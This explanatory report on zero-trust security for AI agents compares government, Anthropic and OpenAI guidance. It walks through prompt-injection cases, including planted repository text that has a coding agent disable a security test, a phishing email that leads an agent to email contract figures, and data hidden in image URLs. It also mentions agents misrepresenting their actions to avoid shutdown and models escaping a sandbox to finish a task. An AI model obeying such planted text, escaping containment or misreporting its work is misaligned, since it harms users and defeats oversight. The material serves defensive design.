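OpenAI bases its design on five principles. Organizations should treat agents as identifiable actors, distinct from their users. They should limit an agent's authority to its task and assume that anything it reads is untrusted. They should enforce boundaries that hold even if the agent is mistaken or misaligned, and record what it does. The fifth principle is to plan the deployment, taking into account where the agent runs and what it can reach.

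OpenAI then names five places for controls:

- **Model and orchestration:** instructions guide the agent's planning and tell it when to ask for help.
- **Agent and tool boundary:** software compares each proposed action with the task.
- **Resource and destination boundary:** the affected system, such as a payment service, enforces its own limits.
- **Runtime and network boundary:** the execution environment restricts what programs can do and which addresses they can reach.
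- **Detection and response:** monitoring finds unsafe activity so that people or programs can intervene.

OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A payment service receives every payment request, whichever agent or tool sent it, so a limit there is harder to bypass than one in a single agent's instructions. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to isolation. Pomerium says each service should accept connections only from callers named in its policy, with network segmentation as a backstop. An intruder who gets past a network boundary gains little if the services behind it reject callers not named in their policies.

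### The requirements compared

The table compares the three guides. The Anthropic column draws on the company's announcement and on accounts by Pomerium, jc-aiwiki and Resilient Cyber.

| Requirement | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Own keys for each agent; no access for agents missing from a trusted registry | Cryptographic identity from the lowest tier; hardware-based at the top | Identity separate from the user's and linked to the task |
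| **Task scope** | Minimum privileges; an authorization check for each request | Role-based at first; per-action checks only at the top tier | Task token, exchanged for narrow, short-lived credentials |
| **Isolation** | Separate domains for high-risk agents | Services that refuse unknown callers; a sandbox per agent from the middle tier | File, network and process limits around the agent |
| **Egress** | Human approval where the cost of error is high; data loss prevention | Output filters; no unnecessary network paths | Blocks on unapproved destinations |
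| **Tool policy** | List of approved tools and versions | Least agency, such as read-only queries | Registry and gateway; review before new actions become usable |
| **Memory** | Monitoring; attention to how trustworthy each source is | Safeguards against poisoning | Isolation and review of stored context |
| **Logging** | All operations, in logs the agent can't alter | Request records at first; full replayable history at the top | Who asked, which agent acted, what changed; minimal sensitive content |
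| **Revocation** | Elevated rights end with the subtask; anomalies trigger automatic restrictions | Automated withdrawal of credentials from the middle tier | Separate steps to stop the work and withdraw its authority |
| **Recovery** | Rollback to known-good behaviour; tested response plans | Versioned configurations; humans decide on containment | Repair of affected systems; response drills |
| **Firmness** | Recommendations, with some flat prohibitions | Graded by tier | Mostly "should", with exceptions for technical limits |
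| **Presumed compromised** | Inputs, tools and the agent itself | Inputs, tools and the agent itself | Mainly inputs and tools; controls must also survive a misaligned agent |

The guides agree most on identity and logging, where they can draw on plenty of older security practice. They give much less detail about memory, which the agencies mostly recommend monitoring.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on software updates. Anthropic recommends automatic updates for infrastructure wherever an outage would be tolerable, because attackers now exploit known flaws so quickly that waiting for approval is the greater risk. OpenAI wants any new action that an update adds to a tool to be blocked until someone reviews it. An organization can follow both recommendations only if it can install security fixes without enabling new features.

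The agencies are the most suspicious of the agent itself. They warn that agents may behave differently during tests or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, and recommend comparing what an agent says it intends with what it does. Yet they suggest having a second agent check new tasks and using agreement among several agents to approve moderately risky actions. If these agents all run on the same model, one hostile text might fool them all.

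### One request through the common design

The guides describe broadly similar designs. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private code repository, where someone has planted text telling the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The steps below follow this request and add controls from the other guides.

1. The developer logs in and asks for the fix. The system issues a task token that names the developer, the agent's runtime and the permitted work: read the code, run approved tests, and open a draft pull request (a proposed change for others to review).
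2. The system confirms that the agent is in the registry and is running unmodified code. Otherwise it refuses to start.
3. The agent starts in a sandbox that can reach only approved addresses. A credential broker, which is a service outside the model, exchanges the task token for short-lived credentials. The model never sees them.
4. The agent reads the planted text and follows it. From this point, the design has to limit the damage without the model's help.
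5. The agent tries to install the package. A gateway between the agent and its tools, acting as the policy enforcement point, finds that the package isn't approved and blocks the request. If the agent tries to download it with a shell command instead, the network boundary blocks the address.
6. The agent disables the security test in its own copy of the code. Editing code is part of the task, so the gateway allows it.
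7. The agent opens the pull request. Its credentials don't let it merge the change into the main code, and the repository's own rules reject any change that disables a required test.
8. The gateway, sandbox and harness send records to a log that the agent can't alter. The blocked installation raises an alert and may automatically reduce the agent's permissions.
9. The credentials expire when the task ends. Responders remove the planted text from the repository.

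The attack in this example fails, but a subtler one might succeed. The planted text could tell the agent to fix the bug in a way that introduces a new weakness. The access checks would not block this, because the agent is allowed to read code, edit it and open a pull request. The company would then depend on its tests and a human reviewer to catch the flaw. OpenAI accepts that the agent may still propose a harmful change, and aims to contain it before it reaches production.

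### Three criticisms

Diffuser complains that Anthropic presents decades of other people's work without citing it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formalized least privilege in 1975, but Anthropic traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then jumps to NIST's 2020 guide, leaving out the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. Diffuser also disputes Anthropic's claim that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. The Defense Department has a 2027 deadline for 91 activities, while civilian agencies had initial objectives for 2024. These mistakes concern history and compliance, and Diffuser judges the technical content competent.

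Age alone does not make these practices weak. The agencies deliberately tell organizations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, and Sean Connelly, a co-author of SP 800-207, argues that the basic tactics of zero trust still apply. But a long record with employees and conventional programs is little evidence of how well the same controls contain a hijacked agent.

A second criticism is that many organizations lack the foundations these designs assume. Resilient Cyber compares deploying the agent controls on top of unfinished zero trust to building a third floor while the foundation is still setting. Large companies have networks that weren't designed to be divided and old systems that can't use modern identity services. If an old database accepts one shared password from every caller, it can't distinguish one agent's task from another's, so a task token is useless there.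 The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list strong authentication, least privilege and expiring credentials among the prerequisites for introducing agents. A company without them could partly remedy this by putting a gateway in front of the old database, provided the agent has no other route to it.

The third criticism is that an agent can cause harm without breaking the rules. Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* calls such agents "authenticated, sandboxed, and still dangerous" and warns of a false sense of security. Anthropic concedes much of this in its announcement. Least agency and per-action checks reduce the problem, but the subtle coding attack would get past both. The criticism is a good reason not to treat a sandbox as proof of safety, but a weaker argument against using one, since an unsandboxed agent could cause the same harm and more.

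### Evidence and interests

None of the three guides comes with a published trial comparing attacks on agents with and without the full design. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners rely on hypothetical scenarios. They do not sell agents, but because they are responsible for national security, they have more reason to fear a breach than to regret slower work. This may partly explain why they insist on low-risk tasks.

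Anthropic sells both the model and a coding agent, and its guide matches many controls to features of Claude Code. Its announcement ends by inviting readers to start using Claude Security. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic offers the guide as a framework for organizations' own evaluation, not as security assurance. OpenAI also sells agents, and its illustrative invoice and coding cases include no measurements, but it tells organizations to test each control at the boundary it protects, using both normal work and realistic attacks.

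Much of the commentary also has a commercial purpose. Pomerium closes its account by offering to help readers reach Anthropic's "Advanced" level. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes the agencies' guide as the first coordinated multi-government security guidance on agents and promotes the firm's own framework.

The agencies acknowledge the lack of proof most openly. They write that results from current evaluation methods can change after small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real deployments. In their view, these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate the security of agents and their architectures.

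## Blast radius: how much harm remains possible

An organization can estimate its agent's blast radius even if it can't prove the agent will behave as intended. The estimate suits assume-breach design because it doesn't depend on how likely an attack is, though it does depend on which harms the organization decides to count.

### Three measures

OpenAI recommends assessing each agent with three measures:

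- **Reachable surface:** everything within the agent's reach, meaning which data and systems it can get into, what it can do there, and where it can send things.
- **Effective blast radius:** the harm that remains possible with security controls enforced.
- **Maximum completed effect:** the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

The shop's email agent can look up any customer and write to any address, so its reachable surface is large. Suppose the shop requires an employee to approve every outgoing email. The agent can still reach the same records, and as OpenAI points out, approving the reply doesn't undo the reading of sensitive ones. But the agent's maximum completed effect is now putting a customer's address in a draft, rather than sending it to a stranger. The effective blast radius shrinks less than this suggests, because the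 employee may approve a bad email and the address may leave by another route.

Other authors use "blast radius" for different parts of this scheme. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses it to mean whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorization decision, which is close to OpenAI's maximum completed effect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization in agents, describes methods that count every resource an agent's permissions lead to, which is closer to the reachable surface. The shop's approval rule would reduce the blast radius under the first definition but not the second, so a buyer should ask a vendor which definition it uses.

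*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows a formula from the way banks estimate losses on loans:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius here is measured in records, accounts, systems or dollars. The probability of a harmful action before a review has the same form as for repeated injection attempts, 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ, where *h* is the chance of a harmful action at each step and *T* is the number of steps. Under this formula, doubling *T* when *h* is small slightly less than doubles the probability, although the paper claims that the increase is more than proportional. With *h* at 0.1%, 100 steps give 9.5% and 200 steps give 18.1%. The paper concedes that *h* is very hard to estimate, because harmful actions are rare and attackers adapt. Assume-breach design avoids having to estimate *h* by supposing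 that the harmful action happens and concentrating on the other two factors.

### Harm that lasts

Severity depends heavily on whether the harm is reversible. A company can restore a deleted record from a backup but can't undo the disclosure of one. Payments and changes to live systems fall in between.

Deletion is reversible only if a backup survives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an incident in which a company lost a database and its backups together because a single identity could reach both. The loss didn't require any data to leave the company. The paper recommends putting control over backups in a separate administrative domain that the agent can't enter through its normal process for requesting more access.

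The cause of the harm can persist too. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, distinguishes four levels of prompt injection by how far the hostile text spreads:

- **Level 0:** it stays in one session and disappears when the session ends.
- **Level 1:** it enters the agent's stored memory and returns in every later session.
- **Level 2:** it passes to another agent in the first agent's output.
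- **Level 3:** it enters a shared database or memory, where any agent that reads the store may pick it up.

McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells security software, but the advice to log every write to an agent's memory as a security event requires no particular product. Anthropic came close to level 3 by accident. After the exercise in which a phishing prompt made Claude send out an employee's credentials, staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

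### Harmless permissions, harmful pairs

OpenAI warns that an agent allowed to both read sensitive data and send messages out can leak that data. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two skills, packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. One skill read an Outlook inbox and the other sent email to any address. The marketplace ClawHub had checked both and labelled them clean.

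The test inbox contained a chief financial officer's message with contract amounts from an audit, and a phishing email that asked for the audit material and named the skill to send it with. The user asked the agent only to check the emails and "handle what's needed". The agent sent the amounts and the vendors' names to the attacker. The test made the attack easier by letting the attacker know which skills the user had installed.

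Li and colleagues then searched 13,598 clean skills and found 612 dangerous chains. On average across nine combinations of agent software and model, 79.2% of these chains worked within two attempts. Some of the skills may not have been clean, however. A second scanner, made by Cisco, flagged at least one skill in 522 of the chains, and only 84 consisted entirely of skills it had labelled safe.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common such pairs are. The study used 651 skills that were individually safe under the paper's rules. Software checked all 211,575 possible pairs for forbidden combinations, such as reading files plus outbound network access, and flagged 22.25% of the pairs. A person then audited a sample of 200 flagged combinations, and only about 18% of the flags held up after weighting for how common each type was. This suggests that roughly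 4% of all pairs are risky, if the flags on any given pair are either all right or all wrong. At that rate, a user who installs ten such skills at random creates 45 pairs and could expect nearly two of them to be risky.

Wang and colleagues also directly asked six models to download and run a script, varying only the installed skills. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair of skills installed and in 17 of 18 with no skills. In their account, the skills determine what an agent can do, and the model determines whether the agent does it. A blast radius estimate covers only what the agent can do.

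### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Checking every combination of permissions is impractical, so developers use shortcuts. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against simultaneously giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Untrusted content can carry an attacker's instructions, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and the external channel lets the agent send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

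A single tool may supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed their contents. Outside channels are easy to overlook because an agent that can load an image or show the user a link can hide stolen data in the web address.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes using software to refuse any set of permissions that would give an agent the full trifecta. It calls an agent with all three "unconditionally exploitable". That is too strong as a prediction, since the best models now resist most injection attempts, but it is a reasonable working assumption for assume-breach design.

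The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens it. Within one session, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta took the name partly from a 2019 rule for programmers of the Chromium browser. Willison (2025) reports in *Chromium Docs* that they may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

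The table tries both shortcuts on five cases.

| Case | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| **A hostile email tells an agent to forward the inbox to a stranger** | Catches it | Catches it |
| **A hostile support ticket tells an agent with no outside channel to delete live records** | Misses it | Catches it |
| **An agent that reads only trusted material deletes a database by mistake** | Misses it | Misses it |
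| **A deceived employee pastes a hostile prompt that sends out credentials** | Catches it only if pasted prompts count as untrusted | The same |
| **One agent saves private data to a shared folder, and another that browses the web reads the folder** | Misses it if designers assess each agent separately | The same |

The deletion ticket shows what Meta gained by adding state changes. Willison welcomed the addition, but objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state. That pair can do harm without any private data. A Meta researcher replied that property B includes every system that matters for the user's security, and Meta changed "safe" to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. For example, an agent that reads strangers' comments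 and posts replies from a company's public account handles no secrets, yet an attacker could make it post something defamatory. The rule covers this case only if someone has already decided that the account is sensitive.

The rule doesn't prevent the database mistake because it is meant to stop prompt injection. Meta's example of an acceptable B and C agent is a coding agent that changes production systems with little human involvement and reads only filtered material. That agent can break something without an attacker. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

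Meta also lets an agent change its pair of properties during a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with communication disabled. But any hostile text from the web is still in the model's input after the switch. Disabling communication keeps the data inside, but the hostile text could still lead the agent to damage any internal systems it can write to.

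Securing the shared folder requires tracking data across agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes labeling files. When an agent writes a file, the file inherits the sensitivity of whatever the agent had read, and any agent that opens the file inherits its label. An enforcement layer then stops that agent from sending data out or running programs until an authorized process has cleared the file. The paper sketches a proof that this works for every channel the layer controls, but the proof can't cover channels that bypass the layer.

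### A bound on exposed records

The trifecta and the Rule of Two test whether a design is dangerous, but they don't measure how much an attacker could take. In a hypothetical deployment, a customer-support agent can read 200,000 records and draft emails, and employees approve each email before it goes out. An attacker hijacks the agent with a hostile message.

The agent needs approval to send but not to read, so it is prudent to treat every record the hijacked agent reads as exposed. For example, the agent could write a draft containing a web image whose address includes customer data. If the employee's email program loads the image, the data leaks before anyone approves the draft.

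The number of exposed records, *E*, then has an upper bound:

*E* ≤ min(*N*, *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃))

*N* is the number of records the agent can reach, and *r* is the highest rate at which it can read them. The three times are the time to detect the attack, the time to stop the agent after detection, and the remaining life of its credential. The credential's remaining life matters because, as OpenAI warns, terminating a task might not invalidate a token already issued to another service. That service could continue reading until the token expires.

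At 50 records a minute, with 10 minutes to detect, 5 to stop and 15 of remaining credential life, the bound is 50 × 30, or 1,500 records. At 1,200 a minute it is 36,000.

| Rate limit | Nobody detects the attack | 10 + 5 + 15 minutes | 10 + 5 minutes, credential revoked at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 a minute** | All 200,000, in about 2.8 days | 1,500 | 750 |
| **1,200 a minute** | All 200,000, in about 2.8 hours | 36,000 | 18,000 |

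Without detection, the rate limit only delays the loss of the whole database, so on Anthropic's test it is a control that merely makes an attack tedious. If detecting and stopping the attack took 67 days, the average time to contain an insider incident in the report Clinton cites, a limit of just two records a minute would still expose about 193,000 records. A rate limit and fast detection together cap the loss, but fast detection alone doesn't, because an agent with no rate limit might copy everything in one query before the first alert.

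The cap holds only if the limit covers everything the attacker can use. If the harness enforces the limit, someone who steals the token can bypass it by querying the database directly. If the attacker can start ten copies of the agent, each with its own allowance, *r* is ten times higher. It is therefore better to enforce the limit at the database, provided the database applies one limit to all the copies combined.

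Detection time may also depend on how fast the attacker reads records. Suppose an alert fires only on unusually fast reading, and an attacker who stays at five records a minute escapes it for a day. That exposes 7,200 records, nearly five times as many as the fast attack that triggered the alert. An alert based on the running total avoids this problem. If it fires at 100 records, and responders need the same 20 minutes to stop the agent and wait for its credential to expire, an attacker reading 50 records a minute can reach at most 100 + 50 × 20, or 1,100.

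A cumulative budget goes further by blocking the agent when it reaches a total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) formalizes this with a score between 0 and 1 for each resource's potential harm and a ceiling for each agent. Before every action, the system deducts from the agent's remaining budget, and it blocks any resource whose score exceeds what is left. An agent can't give another agent a larger budget than its own. Unlike a rate limit, the budget doesn't refill over time, so an attacker can't get around it by working slowly.

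In the support example, a limit of 300 records per task would cap the loss from one task at 300 records, even if nobody noticed the breach. But if every incoming message starts a new task, 100 hostile messages could expose 30,000 records. The company would also need a limit across all of the agent's tasks.

Reducing *N* is often the most effective change. If the database releases only the record of the customer whose message started the task, a hijacked task exposes only that record, no matter how long the response takes.

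### Where the measure fails

Many harms can't be measured by counting records. Disclosing one customer's address to a violent former partner may be worse than disclosing 1,500 order histories. A forged refund is better measured in dollars, and a disabled service in hours. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* applies its formula to one dimension of harm at a time. This is sensible, but it provides no way to combine them.

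A measure that counts only harm also makes every restriction look like an improvement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company that reported, after a year of internal deployments, that overly narrow permissions left agents deciding with incomplete information. McKerchar says pilot projects fail when restrictions make the agent useless. A support agent that can see only the latest message has a small blast radius, but it may refund the same order twice because it can't see the first refund.

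The bound is also only as accurate as the list of paths used to set it. An agent's reach includes delegated tokens, network routes and other services that will act for it, so a list of the tools in its prompt will be incomplete. Reviewing the permissions of Anthropic's incident-response agent would not have revealed that it could get code changed through another agent. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which examines agents on supercomputers, describes a disclosure spread over three agents. One writes a file, another reads protected data, and a third sends material to an approved model provider, and each agent's log looks ordinary. The paper also notes that an agent working on one project inherits its user's access to others, and the permission system does not flag this if the user belongs to both.

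Anthropic warns that a hostile instruction can also pass between agents when a main agent uses helpers to read untrusted material and report back. If the main agent trusts their reports more than raw web pages because they come from inside the system, the instruction can gain authority.

An agent's reach can grow even when nobody changes its permissions. Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and that its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. In April 2026 it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for release. OpenAI's definition of effective blast radius covers all harm that remains possible, including harm from uses of a permission that no one has thought of. An assessor can count only the known uses, so a model upgrade can make the estimate outdated. The support agent's database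 limit would still work after an upgrade, but the new model might find a route to the billing system that the old one had missed.

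## Agent identity, delegated authority and credentials

A database can restrict a support agent to one customer's record only if it can identify which agent is making the request, on whose behalf and for which task. A shared password provides none of this information. How much an organization can limit the damage from a compromised agent therefore depends partly on how the agent identifies itself and what its credentials allow.

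### Why the agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it an employee's login. NIST's *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) describes this as a common pattern. In FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, the chief executive of the security company Xage points out that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or her agent did it. Financial transactions and health records often require non-repudiation, which is proof that prevents people from later denying what they did. A shared account undermines that proof because the employee can always say the agent did it, and this may be true.

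Sharing credentials also prevents the company from giving the agent fewer rights than the employee, because the systems the agent calls can't distinguish between them. An employee who can approve refunds but only wants help summarizing them would give the agent the right to approve them too. To shut out the agent, the company would have to lock the employee's account as well.

Developers often run agents on their own laptops under their own accounts, which is convenient and has the same effect. NIST adds that these agents tend to rely on permanent passwords in local files, and that a company can't easily keep a central register of them. Consumers' agents are even harder to manage, because an online shop has no control over them and may not notice when one logs in with a customer's password. The standards body FIDO is looking at ways to give agents credentials linked to their users, but the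 work is at an early stage.

### The parts of an agent's identity

OpenAI treats an agent's identity as several parts rather than one credential. The table applies them to the shop's email agent.

| Part | What it identifies | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill of materials** | The software behind the agent and where it came from | The versions of its model, harness and email connector |
| **Runtime identity** | The running program that does the work | One copy of the agent on one server |
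| **Task** | The assigned piece of work | Answering a message about a late parcel |
| **Client and session** | The software making the requests, and the stretch of work they belong to | The harness, and its exchange about that message |
| **User or system it acts for** | The source of its authority | The customer who wrote, if the shop limits each task to that customer's rights |

If a faulty connector caused the harm, an investigator can use the bill of materials to find every other agent with the same connector. If planted text caused it, the investigator can use the task to find the message that contained the text. A bill of materials that lists the model would also have recorded the upgrade that led Anthropic's incident-response agent to request code from another agent.

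An agent must be able to prove that its identifier belongs to it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, calls for each agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that ties that identifier to a cryptographic key. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a separate draft from Anthropic, proposes identifiers that a platform can never reassign. If identifiers were reused, a new agent could inherit a deleted agent's permissions, and an investigator might blame the new agent for the deleted one's actions.

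### Three arrangements and who answers for them

In practice, agents act under a service account, a delegated identity or a borrowed human credential. Clinton places these on a spectrum, in that order.

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Anthropic's incident-response agent uses one, and the team that runs such an agent can answer for it. Accountability becomes unclear when many people can give the agent work, because the account name doesn't show who started a task. The shop's agent would use the same account whether it was looking up a record for the stranger or for a genuine customer.

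An agent that borrows a human credential acts through the account of an employee, who is usually at the keyboard. Clinton holds the employee accountable for the outcome, as for anything else done with their credentials. NIST is more wary, because the agent may do things the employee neither understood nor agreed to. The positions are partly compatible. A company can hold employees accountable for their agents, but doing so doesn't help it find out what happened. Clinton also wants telemetry that separates an agent's actions from its user's, which would partly solve that problem.

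A delegated identity names both the agent and the person who gave it authority. This produces the most informative log, but Clinton considers accountability most ambiguous with this type of identity, because the agent carries a person's authority into systems that the person isn't watching. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to tidy up supplier records overnight, and it deletes an active supplier. The log correctly shows that the agent acted for the manager. But the manager may have given a careless instruction, the developers may have included an unnecessary delete tool, and the database administrator may have granted too many permissions. Nothing in a token can establish which of them should be held responsible for the loss. OpenAI therefore wants companies to name an accountable owner for every deployment.

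### From a task to a credential

Task-scoped authority requires a series of credentials, each more limited than the last. Suppose Dana, an account manager, asks an agent to summarize one customer's overdue invoices. The steps below combine OpenAI's design with the draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

1. The runtime proves its identity. Many systems use SPIFFE, a standard for identifying workloads, which are running programs. A provisioning service examines the agent's software and surroundings, such as whether the code is unaltered and which machine it runs on. If these satisfy the company's policy, the service issues a short-lived credential in the agent's name.
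2. Dana delegates authority. The agent redirects her to an authorization server, which issues access tokens under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account. She logs in there and approves the request, so the agent never sees her password. The server returns a code, and the agent has to present its own credential from step 1 to redeem it.
3. The system creates a task token that names Dana, the runtime and the permitted purpose, which is to read this customer's invoices and write a summary.
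4. The agent exchanges the task token for a narrower one. The OAuth standard for this, RFC 8693, lets a program submit one token and receive another. The new token works only at the billing system, allows the agent to read only this customer's invoices, and expires after ten minutes.
5. The billing system checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it. It reads the agent's identifier from one field and Dana's from another, and applies its own rules to both.

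OpenAI writes that "a runtime credential is not task authority." Step 1 shows that the genuine invoice agent is running, which is still true after an attacker hijacks it. The later steps limit what the hijacked agent can do with that identity.

Kasselman and colleagues don't require any particular check for step 1, so a company could rely on evidence from dedicated hardware or just on an operator's assertion. Two products that both use SPIFFE may therefore provide very different assurance about the code they are running.

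The hardest problem is in step 3, where someone or something has to translate Dana's ordinary-language instruction into access rights. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a "mission" and expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't give a method. If the agent's own model translates the instruction, it may ask for too much access. The order also matters, because a model that plans before reading any outside content can't yet be following instructions planted there.

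An agent may also need more access partway through a task. The draft requires the authorization server to approve the extra access, for example after sending a request to Dana's phone. A click on "allow" in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization, because a compromised harness could falsely report that she agreed.

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that a company might use to automate the first step. The platform gives each running agent a new certificate at start-up and deletes its network identity when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes. A stolen certificate is therefore of little use for long, but the agent's files and conversation history remain for the next run, and hostile text in those files could hijack the agent again under its new identity. Benkovich and Valkov work for the company behind Agyn. They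 compare its features with those of rival platforms but don't test it against attacks.

### When one agent delegates to another

Dana's agent now asks a sub-agent to extract the disputed amounts from three of the invoices. At each step, the authority should shrink.

| Holder | What it may do | How long |
|---|---|---|
| **Dana** | View and edit invoices for 400 customers | As long as she has the job |
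| **Main agent, task token** | Read one customer's 20 invoices and write a summary | Until the task ends, or one hour at most |
| **Main agent, billing token** | Read the 20 invoices | Ten minutes |
| **Sub-agent, billing token** | Read three invoices | Two minutes |

If *R*ₖ is the set of rights at one step and *Q* is the set that the next holder requests, the next holder should receive only the rights in both:

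*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∩ *Q*

A hijacked sub-agent could ask for all 400 customers' invoices, but it could receive at most the 20 that the main agent may read. Token exchange guarantees this limit only if the authorization server refuses to issue any token broader than the one submitted.

The narrowing also fails if the sub-agent has broad permissions of its own. A sub-agent with a service account that can read every invoice doesn't need the main agent's token, and may use its own rights to carry out a hijacked request. The sub-agent is then a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. To prevent this, the company has to make the sub-agent use the caller's rights when it works for another agent.

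Agents and tools can also undo the narrowing by passing on their own tokens. Kasselman and colleagues advise against tools forwarding the tokens they receive, because each copy gives attackers another chance to steal one. In their example, an attacker finds an access token in a log or crash report and uses it for a new transaction with a larger amount. A transaction token, an emerging format for calls between the parts of a service, prevents this by fixing the details of one transaction, so a thief who finds a token for a $40 payment can't use it to pay $4,000.

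Support for longer delegation chains is less settled. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, an industry group's commentary, argues that OAuth can support one party acting for another but doesn't fully handle an agent that delegates to a second, which then calls a third. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors, so a standard token can carry the chain that Bhushan wants policy engines to evaluate. Under the RFC, though, the receiving service should treat those earlier actors as information only and base its access decision on the current one.

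When a delegation chain crosses company boundaries, the agent also has to exchange its token for a grant that the other company's authorization server will accept, and that server has to trust the one that vouched for the agent.

### Stolen tokens and hidden secrets

A bearer token works for whoever presents it. Permanent API keys have the same weakness and usually give broad access. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short lifetime helps because a ten-minute token found in yesterday's log has already expired.

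A sender-constrained token works only for a caller who can prove possession of a particular private key. In one such method, the agent signs a short statement for each request. The statement contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the agent's identity token. A thief who copies the token but not the key can't produce a new statement, and the service can reject a reused one because its number is already on record. Storing the key in dedicated hardware makes the key harder to copy.

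A buyer can't tell which kind of token a product uses from the name of the standard it follows. SPIFFE, for example, has several credential formats, and one of them is a bearer credential, as Kasselman and colleagues note. Proof of possession doesn't help against a hijacked agent, because the agent runs where the key is available and its harmful requests therefore carry valid signatures.

A credential proxy keeps credentials away from the agent, which may reveal any secret it can read. The draft forbids giving the language model access to credentials. Clinton goes further and wants no credential worth stealing anywhere in the agent's environment. In the remote version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the sandbox sends each connector request to an outside proxy, which adds the real credential and forwards the request. If planted text tells the agent to print its access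 token, the agent can't do so because the sandbox doesn't contain one.

Agyn, by Benkovich and Valkov, puts each tool in a separate container, an isolated part of the system with its own files and processes, and gives a secret only to the container that needs it. This keeps the secret from the model and from other tools, but an attacker who compromises the tool that uses it can still take it.

A proxy can't determine a request's purpose, so it also performs the requests of a hijacked agent. If the shop's agent asks to email a customer's address to a stranger, the proxy will supply the credential for the email service unless another control blocks the message. A proxy is still worthwhile because this misuse is easier to contain than theft of the credential. A thief with the secret can use it from anywhere, at any speed, until it expires or someone revokes it. An attacker who controls only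 the agent has to work through the proxy, where the company can restrict and record the requests, and loses access when the agent stops. But because the proxy holds many secrets in one place, it needs stronger protection than the agents it serves.

Users can also bypass the proxy by giving the agent a secret that the proxy was supposed to keep from it. MCP's elicitation feature allows requests to the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that such a request could ask for the user's password, although the protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

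### Valid credentials and unwanted actions

An agent's identity lets a company connect an action to a task, so that a separate check outside the model can compare the two. Identity alone doesn't show whether the action served the task, a limit that commenters on NIST's post also raised.

The comparison is difficult because scopes, the permissions written into tokens, often allow more than a task requires. An email service may offer a scope for sending mail, but not one for answering a particular customer about a particular parcel. In comments to NIST, an OpenID Foundation group (2026) describes a mismatch between the detailed results that people and agents expect from access management and the systems organizations have deployed.

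One remedy is Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets software specify the access it needs in structured detail. An invoice agent could request permission to make one payment of $180 to one supplier, instead of a general payments scope. This helps only if the payment service can enforce those details and something other than the agent verifies them. If the authorization server takes the supplier and amount from an approved purchase order, the agent's attempt to renew the document-signing subscription would fail because no order exists for it. If the server instead accepts the agent's own description, the agent can obtain a valid token for the renewal.

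Short-lived credentials also fit poorly with long tasks. According to Clinton, Anthropic already has agents that hold their own accounts and work for several days. A three-day task needs 432 ten-minute credentials in succession. Automatic renewal lets a hijacked agent keep its access, but a person who has to approve each renewal will soon stop reading the requests. NIST compares this "consent fatigue" to attacks that flood people with login prompts until they accept one.

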